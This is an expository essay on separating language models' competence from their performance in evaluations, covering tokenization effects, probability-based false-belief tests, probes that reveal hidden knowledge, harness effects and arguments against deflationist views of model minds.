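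In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence and ends it with the wrong verb may still know the right one. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, presents his argument with the example of a child who fails a test only because she doesn't understand the question's wording.

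Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction without assuming a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. They observe that language model researchers almost always worry about the first case and neglect the second.

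Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factor" for anything that worsens performance without being part of the competence. Deciding which factors qualify is difficult, since "ideal conditions" could be stretched to cover almost anything.

### Letters, formats and instructions

Language models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* explains that a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters inside them. The paper compares this to a problem of perception. Writing the word as "s t r a w b e r r y" gives each letter its own token, which helps test whether the model can count. If it then answers "three", it can count, and its earlier mistake was not evidence that it couldn't. But the mistake would still be evidence against a claim that the model can use what it knows about spelling. Tokens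 also hide pronunciation, which makes puns on sound harder.

The required answer format can also cause a wrong output. A base model, meaning one without post-training, continues text and may not follow instructions. If a question ends with "Respond with either 1 or 2", the model may write another question. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to two possible continuations. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English, and also compared the probabilities of the two sentences directly. The direct comparison often gave better results, so a model could track grammar even when it failed to state a judgement about it.

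*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models, including base models, on what a character in a story believes. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed sees her do it in some versions but not in others. The text ends with "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the model's answer is whichever of "hall" and "study" gets the higher probability. There were 12 such stories with 16 versions each.

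The right answer is the old place if Ed didn't see the move and the new place if he did. The table shows how often OLMo 2 models chose the old place at the end of pretraining, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Parameters | "Thinks", didn't see | "Thinks", saw | "Goes to get", didn't see | "Goes to get", saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
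| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |
| Always correct | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The largest model clearly responds to what Ed saw, though it was never trained to answer questions. But the word "thinks" makes the two larger models more likely to choose the old place, even when Ed watched the keys move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this comes from ordinary writing, where "Ed thinks" often introduces a false belief. Someone who tested the largest model only on "thinks" passages would have reported a misleading accuracy either way, 98% if Ed never saw the move and 35% if he always did.

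Kouwenhoven and colleagues didn't ask the base models direct questions, so they can't tell how much ability a question format would have hidden. Probabilities also don't reveal hidden ability in every model. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) scored 41 open models similarly on the same passages, and only 14 responded reliably to what the character had seen. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy and the best reached 74.5%, compared with about 82.7% for people.

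In the comparison of people and models on nested sentences described earlier, the models did worse because they received less instruction than the people. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had been tested on. The examples were probably too few to teach the grammar, and more likely showed the models what kind of text to continue.

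Millière and Rathkopf add two causes inside the model. The first is too little computation. In their example, somebody puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars "because the ___ were too big". Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat part of its computation before answering, preferred "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more, with the same sentence and parameters. The second is interference. A small transformer trained on clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2) had developed a general method, but memorised answers still interfered with its output. It did well on new sums only after further training had removed the memorised answers.

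A model may also withhold an ability, for instance because post-training has taught it to refuse certain requests.

### Facts that a model ranks but doesn't state

Sometimes a model doesn't give the correct answer however often researchers ask. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families, on about 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, used another language model to grade them, and added the reference answer to the list if it was missing.

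They then scored every answer on the list in different ways. Two of the scores use only a model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, and the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. A third comes from a linear probe that reads the model's internal activity. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have learned the tested facts itself. For each question and each kind of score, they calculated

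K = (pairs in which a right answer scores above a wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
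| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of about 76%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet the probe, using Gemma's internal activity, ranked both right answers first.

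For all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe achieved a higher average K than any score based on output probabilities. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best such score, with a lead of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The models never generated a right answer to 56% of the questions. In about a sixth of these failures, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one. The figure drops to 7.2% of all questions when counting only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

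A perfect K doesn't imply much confidence. The probe gave "Volvo" a score of only 0.080, barely ahead of "BMW Group". The added right answers came from a database, while the wrong ones came from the models, so the probe may have responded partly to differences in form. Adding wrong names from the same database would test this. The practical benefit was small. Choosing each model's answer with the probe raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, or to 32.0% when the researchers supplied the missing right answers.

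Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge and define knowledge by the ranking of answers. By the definition used here, information that only an outside probe can extract isn't yet knowledge, because the model has to be able to use it. The "True" scores are better evidence because they come from the model's own output. In every comparison, they ranked answers better than the probability of generating them did, and for Llama they came fairly close to the probe. Llama could evidently use some facts to check answers but not to produce them.

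### One model, two scores

A harness, which van Duijn and colleagues define as the code that wraps around a model, can make as much difference as the wording of a question. It writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls other programs and keeps track of what has happened.

In one example, language models failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi, but played reasonably well with added steps for explicit reasoning and checking. In a hypothetical case, a model might solve 60% of a set of puzzles with a simple harness and 95% with one that also stores notes for it between attempts.

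The score of 60% is then not the limit of what the model can do, but the model and the harness achieved the 95% together. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the storage in a harness to a notebook, which some philosophers count as part of a person's thinking if the person consults it reliably. Someone who does long multiplication on paper still has to know how to multiply, but a notebook that already contains the products supplies part of the calculation.

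Researchers can't tell from the two scores alone which kind of help the second harness gave. They could switch its features on one at a time and give them to a weaker model. If the weaker model's score also jumped to 95%, the harness would account for most of the improvement.

### When is an excuse fair?

A sceptic can reasonably object that so many excuses make the claim of competence impossible to test. A defender could blame one failure on tokens, another on the format and a third on the harness, so no result would ever count against the model.

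Researchers can test each excuse for a model's failure by treating it as a prediction. Before the test, whoever defends the model's ability names the obstacle and predicts how the model will perform without it. The researchers then remove the obstacle without supplying the answer. If the model still fails, the prediction was wrong. Millière and Rathkopf's conditions for an auxiliary task demand limit which obstacles the defender may name. The demand must worsen performance and be conceptually independent of the ability in question. Reporting a judgement about grammar is independent of tracking grammar, but addition can't count as an obstacle to arithmetic because it is part of arithmetic.

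In the stories about Ed, a defender might claim that the word "thinks" hides the largest model's ability to follow what Ed saw. Replacing "thinks" with "goes to get" can't reveal the answer, because the same replacement appears in stories with opposite right answers. The replacement raises the model's overall accuracy from 67% to 79%, which supports the claim. The smallest model scores close to chance either way, with 52% for "thinks" and 51% for the replacement, so its results don't support the same claim. However, this interpretation came after the results, and a proper test would predict the effect on a model that nobody has tried.

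Another experiment by Kouwenhoven and colleagues shows how helping a model can give it the answer. They measured how the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with post-training differed between the two wordings, then added this difference to the model's activity while it processed "goes to get" stories. Accuracy rose when the character hadn't seen the move and fell when he had, because the change had pushed the model towards one of the two answers. Testing only stories in which he hadn't seen the move might have led someone to conclude that the model had a hidden ability.

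It can be hard to agree on whether a wrong answer shows that a model lacks an ability or that something kept the model from using it. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places forward. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models such puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a program. People have to count too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. Numbering the letters in the prompt would remove most of the counting, so the model would mainly have to find the rule. If it still couldn't solve the puzzles, Webb's explanation would be much less convincing.

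Researchers should judge models and people by the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's name for judging other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of human competence. A researcher does this by demanding near-perfect grammar from a network while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. The paper accepts that some of a model's errors may deserve the same excuse, but it also considers that human competence may be closer to human performance than linguists have assumed, in which case people's mistakes should also count as evidence of their competence.

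### What a debunker has to show

*Deflating Deflationism* examines this dispute for mental states in general. Deflationists hold that it is always wrong to attribute mental states to language models. One of their strategies relies on failures of robustness. They argue that a model with an ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so failing at one makes the ability a worse explanation of the model's successes elsewhere.

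The paper accepts this reasoning in principle but argues that it proves less than deflationists often think. A failure counts against an ability only if a lack of that ability explains it better than an obstacle does. People also make systematic mistakes. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies and the surgeon says, "That boy is my son!" The usual answer is that the surgeon is the mother, and models have given it even when the riddle was changed so that the mother dies instead. A hasty association with a familiar question could explain both errors. Such a failure is therefore compatible with an ability to reason, though this does not show that the models had that ability.

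Robustness tests also depend on decisions that nobody knows how to make precisely. Researchers use new questions to rule out memorised answers, but they have no agreed measure of how new a question must be. Changing only a name in the question would hardly be enough. Researchers also have to decide how narrowly to define the ability they are testing. For example, people often feel uncomfortable when they see evidence against their beliefs, but it is debatable whether a system without that reaction lacks beliefs or merely differs from people.

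The other strategy appeals to how a model works or how developers trained it, as in "it's just predicting the next token". To make a mental explanation unnecessary in this way, *Deflating Deflationism* argues, a debunker has to establish two things:

- **Competition.** The two explanations must be rivals, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. An account of someone's neurons doesn't obviously rule out that she reached for a glass because she was thirsty. Likewise, predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a reasoning task.
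- **Better explanation.** The debunker's account must also be the better one. It may be simpler, but simplicity decides the matter only if the accounts are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next token" fits every possible output, so it doesn't tell us which tasks a model will fail.

Some deflationists argue instead that models don't understand because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They then have to show that understanding requires such a history and that nothing in a model's training could take its place, both of which are hard to show. The argument also has little bearing on knowledge as defined here.

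Deflationists have a much stronger case when models report experiences, as *Deflating Deflationism* concedes. Human writing is full of descriptions of pain, so a model trained to predict it would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. This explanation of the reports competes with the claim that the model is in pain.

Deflationists can make a similarly strong case about knowledge if they name a specific shortcut. The simple rule "After 'thinks', choose the old place" predicts both the 98% accuracy of the largest OLMo 2 model and most of its mistakes in stories where Ed saw the move. Van Duijn and colleagues cite another example, from Tom McCoy and colleagues, in which GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. A deflationist who thinks that models mostly produce likely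 text would expect this, while a defender has to explain why decoding should depend so much on the message's content.

Even so, 13% is far more than GPT-4 could have achieved by guessing unlikely sentences. It must have had some way to decode them, but the method was unreliable, and a strong tendency towards likely text could override it. Models trained to reason in writing do much better on such tasks, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is. The ability to decode and the shortcut of producing likely text both help explain these results, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

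*Deflating Deflationism* defends the modest position that researchers can attribute knowledge and beliefs to models in an undemanding sense but should be cautious about attributing consciousness. It relies partly on the fact that people readily talk about models as if they had minds, which it treats as evidence that later findings could overturn. This evidence is weak because, as the paper acknowledges, people can also mistakenly attribute a mind to ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot. The experiment that replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much better evidence about knowledge, because it tested whether several different answers depended on the same information.
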